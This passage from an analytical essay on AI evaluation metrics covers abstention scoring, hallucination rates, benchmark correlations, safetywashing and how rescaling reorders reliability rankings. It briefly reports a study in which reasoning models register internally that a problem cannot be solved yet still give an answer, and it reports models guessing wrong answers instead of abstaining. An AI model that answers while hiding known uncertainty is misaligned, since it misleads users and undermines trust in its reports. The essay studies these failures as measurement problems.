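Right-or-wrong grading also needn't hurt a model that can follow instructions. If a test's instructions are "make your best guess", the model can guess on the test and still answer "I don't know" to users. The harm then comes mostly from tests that don't state their scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest that wording for a target of zero, but they leave open whether existing models adjust their behaviour to a stated target.

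Kalai and colleagues also want confidence targets in SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, but the case for them seems weaker there. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, argues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that a model should never make up facts but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. A failed repair does little harm when automatic tests catch it, whereas an invented court case may go unnoticed until a judge looks it up. The penalty should therefore depend on the task. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider it impractical because harm varies with the application and the user, so they settle for explicit targets, even if these are somewhat arbitrary.

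Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude, as they acknowledge. A long biography with one wrong date would count as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. A model can also express doubt by hedging or asking a question instead of saying "I don't know".

Leaderboards have changed only a little since the paper appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company combined nine tests into its main index as of late November 2026. Four tests scored pass or fail on each attempt make up 45% of the index, and a measure of how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer makes up 5%.

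### Questions without answers

Some questions have a false premise or leave out something essential, so no one should answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets covering such questions, as well as questions with unknown answers, outdated information or room for subjective interpretation. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it focused on.

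We would expect that result if right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess, but it could have other causes. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't say so. If that is right, the failure to abstain is partly a matter of behaviour, not just knowledge. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current systems.

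When a question is unanswerable, the tester knows that abstaining is correct and doesn't have to decide how to weigh abstentions against wrong answers. But a system that never answers would get full marks, so the score, like a jailbreak score, should be reported with a measure of over-refusal.

### The Omniscience index

The Omniscience test covers the opposite case, where every question has an answer and the model may or may not know it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer from memory, without web search, after an instruction to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades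 each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. The penalty is 1, which makes the confidence target 0.5. As Jackson and colleagues describe the instruction, it tells models that errors are bad but gives no number. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% will decline questions on which it has a 60% chance, and lose an expected 0.2 points on each.

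The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it lacks the right one. This rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. For system B, the hallucination rate is 14/44, or 32%, but only 20% of its answers are wrong.

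In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 led on accuracy, while Claude 4.1 Opus led the index. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a system that scored zero by answering nothing would have come fourth. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. As of 1 November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the leader on accuracy, with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader on the index, now called the net score, with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and Fable 5.1 had 46. Carbon was not in the top three for accuracy.

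The table shows why the leaders differ. The shares of wrong answers, Carbon's accuracy, the last column and some of the other entries are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures. Scores from the two years are not comparable because the questions changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score (penalty 1) | Score at penalty 3 |
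|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | −108 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | −57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | −50 |
| **November 2026** | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 |

Fable 5.1 leads Carbon only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. Among the four older models, GPT-5 drops from joint first to last at a penalty of 1, behind Claude 4.5 Haiku, which is less than half as accurate. At a penalty of 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku comes first.

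The same model sometimes ranks first on both accuracy and the index. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro first on the index, but by August its *AA-Omniscience* page showed Claude Fable 5 first on both.

The index can also give the same score to models that behave differently. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 in September, the newer model had higher accuracy, 67.2% against 65.4%, but also a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% against 63.6%. It gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so the index scored the two models equally. A user who gives errors more weight than the index does should prefer the older model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 likewise gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination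 rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

Artificial Analysis weighs wrong answers against right ones differently when it includes Omniscience in its main index. There it uses accuracy, weighted at 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, instead of the net score. The implied penalty for a wrong answer then varies from system to system. For system B, a wrong answer lowers the index about 1.8 times as much as a right answer raises it.

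Under this formula, Fable 5.1 would score slightly lower if it turned one abstention into a right answer. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and the other 10 are abstentions or partly correct answers. One more right answer would raise its accuracy to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 errors would then be divided by 31 questions it didn't get right instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11 points. The net score doesn't have this fault, because each right answer always adds the same amount.

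A tester who needs a single column for abstention would do better with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, based on how serious an error would be in the intended use and stated in the prompt. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions beside it takes almost no extra work, and lets readers who weigh errors differently work out their own ranking.

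## Checking whether one number would be enough

Separate columns for calibration, paraphrase stability, resistance to attack and abstention are useful only if they sometimes rank systems differently. If one system in every pair matched or beat the other on every measure, nobody would need to argue about weights, and a single order would lose only the size of the gaps between systems.

If several measures all reflect one underlying quality, a single number that averages them could be more accurate than the separate measures. Every measure contains some noise, from wrong answer keys to an unlucky choice of questions, and averaging partly cancels these errors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that although one flawed mathematics benchmark is a problem, many flawed benchmarks of the same ability can still give a good estimate of it.

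Before choosing a rule, a tester can measure whether the properties of AI systems rise and fall together.

### Correlations and shares of variance

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similarly two measures rank the same systems. The tester ranks n systems on each measure, takes the difference d between each system's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

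with a small correction for ties. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give something near 0. Because the formula squares the differences, one system that moves a long way has a large effect, which is less true of Kendall's tau.

Twelve metrics have 66 pairwise correlations, so researchers usually summarise them with principal component analysis. They rescale every measure to the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of measures that varies most from system to system. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance is the figure that papers quote. If m measures all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share is

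(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

so twelve measures that correlate at 0.7 give a share of 72%.

That is weaker evidence for using one number than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve, two measures with a correlation of 0.7 still put about a quarter of all pairs of systems in opposite orders. A ranking by the first component would disagree with a ranking by any one of the twelve measures on about 18% of pairs.

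Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it assumes that each score is the sum of a part shared with other measures and a part specific to that measure, which includes measurement error. Principal components account for all the variation, including noise. Both methods require a decision about how many dimensions to keep. A common way to decide is parallel analysis, which keeps only the dimensions that account for more variation than those found in random data with the same number of systems and measures.

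*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) lists earlier studies that found one general factor, three factors and eight factors, and attributes the differences partly to the rules for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* points to the same conflict and argues that the tests must cover most of the relevant abilities. Neither method can find a dimension that none of the tests measures.

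### How far capability fits on one scale

Most of this research is about capability. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns describes, used principal components to compress models' benchmark scores into a few numbers, then used those numbers to predict performance on other tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) as evidence that benchmark performance is sometimes nearly one-dimensional. This pattern is related to "single-peaked" rankings, which make it easier to combine measures by voting.

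Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that each model has one level of capability and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that converts this level into an expected score. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The fit is good, although according to the paper one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

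The correlations behind the index are fairly high. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and correlations between different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, are nearly as high as those within a subject. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so it only partly counts as a second confirmation.

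Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agent work, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement held for the linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with decision-tree methods. So a second or third number seems to add a little.

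Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds a second dimension, though it is borderline by parallel analysis. The first component captures about half the variance. Models that score high on the second component are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude.

The same post offers two explanations for the dominant first component. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, or the abilities may be separate and developers may improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. But if the second is right and developers don't work on reliability, it could stay the same while every capability score rises.

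### When the correlation comes from the sample

Models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Someone choosing among this year's systems is comparing a much narrower range of ability, where the measures may disagree more.

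Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. A similar problem appears in an older set of open models, where Kearns attributes the dominant factor largely to model size.

Small samples can also mislead in either direction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two agent-safety tests and found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, as if models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

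Models from the same developer are not independent evidence, because they often share training methods and data. Wang and colleagues' estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out. Removing closely related models can also make scores look more one-dimensional. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the first factor's share rose to 90%.

### Which safety measures follow capability

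These studies don't show that reliability lies on the same scale as capability, since most of their benchmarks only count right answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the connection directly. They used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score for 26 chat models, and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

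The results were hard to predict from the names of the properties. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. Older adversarial tests, which alter text to mislead a model, had correlations between 0.46 and 0.82. For three kinds of jailbreak the correlations ran from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to break. Averaging both kinds of test into one "robustness" score would combine measures that move in opposite directions as capability rises.

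How closely calibration tracked accuracy depended on the calibration metric. Across models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while for a measure closely related to expected calibration error the correlation was only 0.20. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the Brier score that depends on how often a model is right. They conclude that the Brier score is useful for comparing calibration methods on one model but misleading for comparing different models.

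These models are old, but later work on agents supports the general finding. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of agents' tendency towards unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. Wang and colleagues ran three agent-safety tests on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work. The median correlation between the safety benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis retained no common factor.

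Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of metric matters within a single test. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its official F1 score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU accuracy, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. The F1 score is also flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five of the 21 models.

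### The test on the Princeton tracker

Princeton University's table has enough data for the same check on reliability. The first column of figures below gives each measure's rank correlation with accuracy across all 15 agents. The second uses only the seven agents with accuracy above 60%, the ones a buyer would probably consider.

| Measure | All 15 agents | Seven most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
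| Predictability (Brier) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Safety | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Robustness | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.42 | −0.68 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.15 | 0.36 |

With 15 agents, two unrelated measures would give a correlation beyond ±0.52 about one time in twenty, so the bottom three figures in the first column could be chance. With seven agents the threshold is nearly 0.8, and no figure in the second column reaches it. The −0.68 looks like a trade-off between accuracy and discrimination, but so did the −0.64 that Wang and colleagues found with seven models.

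Gemini 3.5 Flash also accounts for much of the low rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC. It ranks first on accuracy and joint last on AUROC, and it contributes more than half of the sum of squared rank differences (d²). Across the other 14 agents, the correlation is 0.72.

The high correlation for the Brier score is easier to explain. An agent that reports the same confidence c after every task gets an expected score, on the tracker's scale, of

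1 − c² + (2c − 1) × accuracy

If c is 80%, the score is 0.36 + 0.6 × accuracy. The agent's confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, yet its score rises by 0.06 for every ten percentage points of accuracy. All 15 published scores are within 0.10 of this line, and 11 are within 0.05. The predictability column therefore mostly measures accuracy.

The same thing happens to calibration error, contrary to what Ren and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. The tracker's least accurate agent gets 16.7% of its tasks right and has a calibration error of 0.64, the same as if it had reported about 81% confidence on every task. An agent with 80% accuracy that reported 81% confidence every time would have an error of only 0.01. When weak and strong agents are all confident, calibration error mainly measures how often they are wrong.

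This carries over into the overall ranking, which has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Replacing the Brier score with AUROC lowers that correlation to 0.72. Part of the 0.88 comes from the scoring formula rather than from a link between capability and reliability.

The three groups in the overall score are much less strongly correlated. The correlation is 0.47 between predictability and robustness, 0.45 between predictability and consistency, and only 0.17 between consistency and robustness. Their first principal component accounts for 58% of the variance. For three unrelated measures, that share would be a third in a very large sample, but with only 15 agents, chance would raise it to nearly half. On this evidence, one number is not enough for the tracker, and the case for using one is weakest among the leading agents.

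### Will capable systems be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary because sufficiently capable systems will also be reliable. An agent that succeeds at everything is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. They accept this argument for perfectly accurate agents, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve.

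How close to perfect an agent has to be depends on the property. For outcome consistency, this can be calculated exactly from the tracker's formula, which averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of the agent's five attempts at a task that succeed. An agent with overall accuracy a gets the lowest possible score, (2a − 1)², when it succeeds equally often on every task.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible |
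|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

At 80%, roughly where the tracker's best agents are, accuracy says little about consistency. At 99% it settles the matter almost completely.

In practice, agents with nearly equal accuracy differ on other measures. The second- and fourth-ranked agents both get about 79% of tasks right, but score 0.84 and 0.78 for consistency. The tenth and fourteenth both get about 28% right, but their Brier-based scores are 0.59 and 0.46. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always use the same one.

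Their reply is stronger for public benchmarks than for some buyers. A company that needs an agent for one narrow, easy job may find several that succeed 99.9% of the time, and it would gain little from ranking them on consistency or calibration. It would still need to know how much damage the remaining failures do and how well each agent resists attack.

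## Putting the measures on one scale

Most people who combine reliability measures average them, which assumes that a step on one measure is worth a known number of steps on another. But test results rarely come on a common scale. A system might have a calibration error of 0.04, an AUROC of 0.7, an attack success rate of 12% and a grade of B for abstention. Lower is better for the first and third, and the B isn't a number. People usually convert every result to a score between 0 and 1, but there are several ways to do this, and they can produce different rankings.

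### Four kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements by how much of the number is arbitrary. Williams (2021) explains the reasoning in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*: if two sets of numbers record the same observations equally well, a conclusion shouldn't depend on which set the researcher used. Hedden and Nebel (2024) describe the main kinds of scale in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* by which changes to the numbers lose no information.

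| Scale | Allowed changes to a score x | Example | What the numbers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | letter grades | which is higher |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | Celsius | which of two gaps is larger |
| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | length, run time | that one is twice the other |
| Absolute | none | counts, proportions | the value itself |

Ordinal scores can't be meaningfully averaged, because the result depends on the numbers chosen for the grades. Rabanser and colleagues grade each breach of a rule by an agent as low, medium or high in severity, and code these grades as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If one agent commits two medium breaches and another commits one low and one high, their mean severities are 0.5 and 0.625, so the first agent looks less harmful. Coding medium as 0.75 would keep the grades in the same order but raise the first agent's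 mean to 0.75, making it look more harmful. Averaging with the original codes therefore means treating one high breach as equal to two medium ones.

Letter grades have the same problem, and adding up many of them doesn't fix it. Williams points out that a sum of ordinal items may look more like a bell curve but still doesn't show whether two gaps are equal. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a statistical alternative, the Rasch model, which estimates a continuous scale from the pattern of many raters' answers to several questions, so a tester who has only one letter per system can't use it.

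Means of a single measure make sense on an interval scale, because a and b change every system's mean in the same way. Averaging different measures requires more. If a tester multiplies one measure by ten and leaves another alone, both are still valid interval scales, but the order of the averages can change. An arithmetic mean therefore needs an agreed exchange rate between the units. A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, needs only ratio scales, since multiplying one measure by ten multiplies every system's product by ten. (Hedden and Nebel also discuss a theorem on mixed scale types, which they think rests on too strict a view of measurement.)

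Most reliability measures are absolute in the formal sense, because they are proportions or are calculated from proportions. But a well-defined number can still be a poor measure of the quality that people care about:

- Calibration error has a true zero, and an error of 0.04 is twice an error of 0.02. Subtracting it from 1 hides this, because 0.96 and 0.98 look almost the same.
- AUROC is a proportion too, but its natural starting point is 0.5, the score for useless confidence, and not zero.
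- Accuracy ratios, such as the tracker's prompt robustness, have a true zero and no unit.
- Attack success is a proportion for one stated number of attempts. A system that gives way on 2% of independent attempts is half as vulnerable as one that gives way on 4%, but only to a single attempt. After a hundred, the figures are 87% and 98%.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over how much this matters. One of their standard measures, reciprocal rank, gives 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. Dropping from first to second place lowers the score three times as much as dropping from second to third. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) proposes replacing each value with its position among the possible values, so that the steps are equal. This substantially changed the order of the averages and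 the results of significance tests. The information scientist Moffat took the argument to mean that researchers should discard or adapt familiar measures. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) rejects that reading as reductive.

A buyer may care much more about the difference between first and second place than about other differences of the same size on the scale. Williams thinks researchers should examine the assumptions behind each analysis rather than follow Stevens' rules mechanically. For a reliability ranking, the assumption to examine is that a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is worth as much as one from 0.90 to 0.95. The second rise halves the number of failures, which may make it worth far more in a system that works unsupervised.

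### Five ways to rescale

Testers mostly use one of five formulas, here for a measure x on which higher is better:

- min-max: (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest scores among the systems tested
- fixed target: (x − floor) / (target − floor), with results below 0 or above 1 cut off
- z-score: (x − mean) / standard deviation
- percentile: rank from the bottom / (n + 1), where n is the number of systems
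- reference system: x / the reference system's score

The table applies each formula to the consistency, predictability and robustness scores of the five tracker agents that no other agent dominates, then takes an unweighted mean for each agent. The fixed-target column uses an invented floor of 0.5 and target of 0.95 for all three. The reference is the seventh-ranked agent.

| Published rank | No rescaling | Fixed target | Reference system | Min-max | Z-score | Percentile |
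|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 (1st) | 0.815 (1st) | 1.101 (1st) | 0.619 (3rd) | 0.21 (3rd) | 0.56 (joint 1st) |
| 2 | 0.863 (2nd) | 0.807 (2nd) | 1.095 (2nd) | 0.631 (1st) | 0.23 (2nd) | 0.50 (joint 3rd) |
| 3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.850 (3rd) | 0.763 (3rd) | 1.074 (3rd) | 0.623 (2nd) | 0.26 (1st) | 0.56 (joint 1st) |
| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 0.833 (4th) | 0.733 (4th) | 1.051 (4th) | 0.463 (4th) | −0.17 (4th) | 0.50 (joint 3rd) |
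| 7 | 0.800 (5th) | 0.637 (5th) | 1.000 (5th) | 0.333 (5th) | −0.52 (5th) | 0.39 (5th) |

Three different agents can come first depending on the formula, even though the test results and nominal weights stay the same. The top three are close enough for noise to reorder them, but the formulas also favour different agents for a systematic reason. Robustness varies by only 0.05 among these five agents, while consistency varies by 0.14 and predictability by 0.13. Min-max rescales all three ranges to run from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.01 becomes 0.20 in robustness but only 0.07 in consistency. This gives the same order as a weighted mean of the original scores with 57% of the weight on robustness. With z-scores, that weight is 59%.

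Rescaling has thus given most of the influence to the property that separates the agents least. Most agents are near the ceiling on two of the three robustness metrics, so much of the remaining variation may be noise. But keeping the original scores isn't neutral either, because the properties that vary most then decide the order. The tracker's scores all run from 0 to 1, but that doesn't make the same difference in score equally important for every property.

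Min-max is also very sensitive to outliers, so adding a weak agent that nobody would buy can change which of the good ones ranks first. Suppose we add a sixth agent with 0.75 for consistency, 0.75 for predictability and 0.50 for robustness. The range for robustness grows from 0.05 to 0.49, so the rescaled differences among the original five shrink to about a tenth of their former size. The agent that was originally first, and that min-max had moved to third, returns to first with 0.92 against 0.87 for the second. Z-scores also put it first, because the outlier greatly increases the standard deviation.

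Percentiles limit how much one very bad agent can affect the ranking, since the worst agent counts as last however bad it is. The first-ranked agent and Gemini 3.5 Flash remain tied at the top. But percentiles still depend on which other agents are in the table. The new agent breaks the tie between the second-ranked agent and GPT-5.5 because its consistency falls between theirs. Like any ranks, percentiles also don't reflect the size of the gaps, so on predictability the step from 0.71 to 0.80 counts as much as the step from 0.80 to 0.81.

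*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, considers several transformations of scores, including percentiles and the logit. The logit, log(s / (100 − s)) for a percentage s, spreads out scores near 0 and 100. With natural logarithms, a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, compared with 0.04 for a rise from 50% to 51%. The logit suits a buyer who cares about halving the number of failures, but it also magnifies noise in scores near 100%.

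If a measure is rescaled between fixed limits, one system's score doesn't depend on the others. *WoW* (2025), a paper on a world model for robots, uses this method for measures of generated video. One measure, on which lower is better, has limits of 0 and 2,000. The limits also determine how much the measure counts in the ranking. If every system scored between 100 and 300, the best and worst would differ by only 0.1 after rescaling, and the measure would hardly affect the order. For ratings, the limits can be the ends of the rating scale, as in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of the same texts on 16 different scales.

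A fixed target is usually the best choice for a reliability ranking, provided that the tester can justify it and sets it before seeing the results. For example, a company might set its limit at 1% wrong refunds because that is the most it can tolerate. The worst score in this year's table is harder to justify as a reference point because it depends on which systems were tested. Capping scores at the target also removes credit for improvements that the buyer doesn't need. With a target of 0.95, the seventh-ranked agent gets no more credit for its robustness of 0.99 than it would for 0.95.

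A property can also gain weight because more columns measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the fitted capability score. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this in one case by averaging their two measures of how similar an agent's actions are from run to run and including only the average in their consistency score.

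### The argument over reference machines

Computer engineers compare machines by timing each one on several programs and dividing each running time by a reference machine's time on the same program, so that long programs don't outweigh short ones. They have argued about this practice since the 1980s. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned that taking the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

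In one of their examples of the problem, program 1 makes up 60% of the workload and program 2 makes up 40%. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| | Machine X | Machine Y | Machine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean, times divided by X's | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Arithmetic mean, times divided by Y's | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
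| Arithmetic mean, times divided by Z's | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of the times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Arithmetic mean of the times | 28 | 38 | 32 |

Each machine looks fastest when it is the reference, so any manufacturer could make its machine rank first by dividing by that machine's times. The geometric mean prevents this because the geometric mean of a machine's ratios equals the geometric mean of its times divided by that of the reference's times, and this divisor is the same for every machine. Y therefore comes first whichever machine is the reference.

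Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He argued that the final measure of speed is the time needed to finish a fixed amount of work. Y takes the longest to finish this workload, at 38 compared with 28 and 32, yet it ranks fastest by geometric mean. Smith proposed adding up the actual times first and dividing by a reference afterwards, if at all.

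Smith is right if the buyer will run this mix of programs. But the lengths of test programs often don't reflect their importance. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) gives the example of a machine that takes 503 seconds on one standard program and 113 on another, though the longer program is not 4.5 times as important. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when equal percentage changes matter equally, and an arithmetic or harmonic mean when the total matters. SPEC, a non-profit organisation that publishes standard computer benchmarks, still uses the geometric mean of ratios to a reference machine in its 2026 suite.

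The choice still affects AI rankings. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 coding agents could speed up 32 scientific programs. Its main score is the average share of the original run time saved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first on that score with 67.4%, against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus leads Sonnet by 3.94 to 3.83 on the geometric mean of the speedups. The main score gives little extra credit for very large speedups, since a program that runs 10 times as fast earns 90% and one that runs 100 times as fast earns 99%. The provider's safety system also stopped three of Opus's runs, which counted as failures.

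Liu and colleagues also tried a different reference, in which they improved the settings of some of the original programs without changing the code. GLM-5.2 went from leading Grok 4.6 by 34.0% to 33.9% to trailing it by 31.6% to 31.7%. Rescoring the same programs can move a result by about 1.5 points, so the swap itself is meaningless, but it is an example of the effect that Fleming and Wallace described.

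Reliability measures have no equivalent of total time, because a calibration error can't be meaningfully added to an attack success rate the way Smith added seconds. A company could follow his advice by estimating the money or staff hours it loses to each kind of failure and adding those up, but few have the data.

The geometric mean isn't a safe default either. A zero on one property makes the whole score zero. The order can also depend on whether the tester uses success rates or failure rates. Suppose one system fails 1% of one test and 20% of another, and a second system fails 5% of both. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 4.5% for the first system and 5% for the second, so the first ranks higher. The geometric mean of the success rates is 89% for the first and 95% for the second, so the second ranks higher.

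### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score and apply it to ten open models on five sets of questions. It is the plain mean of three parts:

calibration = 1 − calibration error / largest error among the models

robustness = 1 − average drop in accuracy / accuracy on the original questions

uncertainty = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

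The drop in accuracy comes from typos, paraphrases and deliberately misleading synonyms. The uncertainty formula sensibly sets chance performance at zero, but this also doubles every difference in AUROC. The calibration formula makes every model's score depend on the worst model, Falcon-7B, whose error is 0.062. Falcon-7B automatically scores zero, although an average gap of six percentage points between confidence and accuracy is far from the worst possible result.

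The order of two other models can therefore depend on whether Falcon is in the table. The example below uses the published calibration errors, robustness scores and uncertainty scores.

| | Gemma 2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Robustness | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Composite with Falcon-7B in the table | 0.5924 | 0.5918 |
| Composite without Falcon-7B | 0.5744 | 0.5753 |

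Gemma 2 leads Scout by 0.05 on the sum of robustness and uncertainty. Scout's calibration error is 0.003 lower, and the formula divides that difference by the largest error in the table. With Falcon included, the largest error is Falcon's 0.062, so the difference adds 0.048 to Scout's relative score, slightly too little to overtake Gemma 2. Without Falcon, the largest error is LLaMA-3-7B's 0.057, so the difference adds 0.053 and Scout leads. Scout would also overtake Gemma 2 if Falcon's developers reduced its error to just below 0.060. The ranking therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third.

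The gaps are less than 0.001. Salla and colleagues warn that even a difference of 0.01 isn't statistically meaningful, so the gaps are too small to justify choosing one of the two models over the other. A more extreme outlier could reverse a much larger gap, as the sixth agent did in the tracker example. Salla and colleagues tried different weights and left out one dataset at a time, but they leave other ways of rescaling to future work.

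### Errors in the published scores

Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent with one another. The last column of the table below shows the composite recalculated from the published calibration errors and AUROCs, with the published robustness scores unchanged.

| Model | Calibration, published | Calibration, by the formula | Composite, published | Mean of the published parts | Composite, recalculated |
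|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
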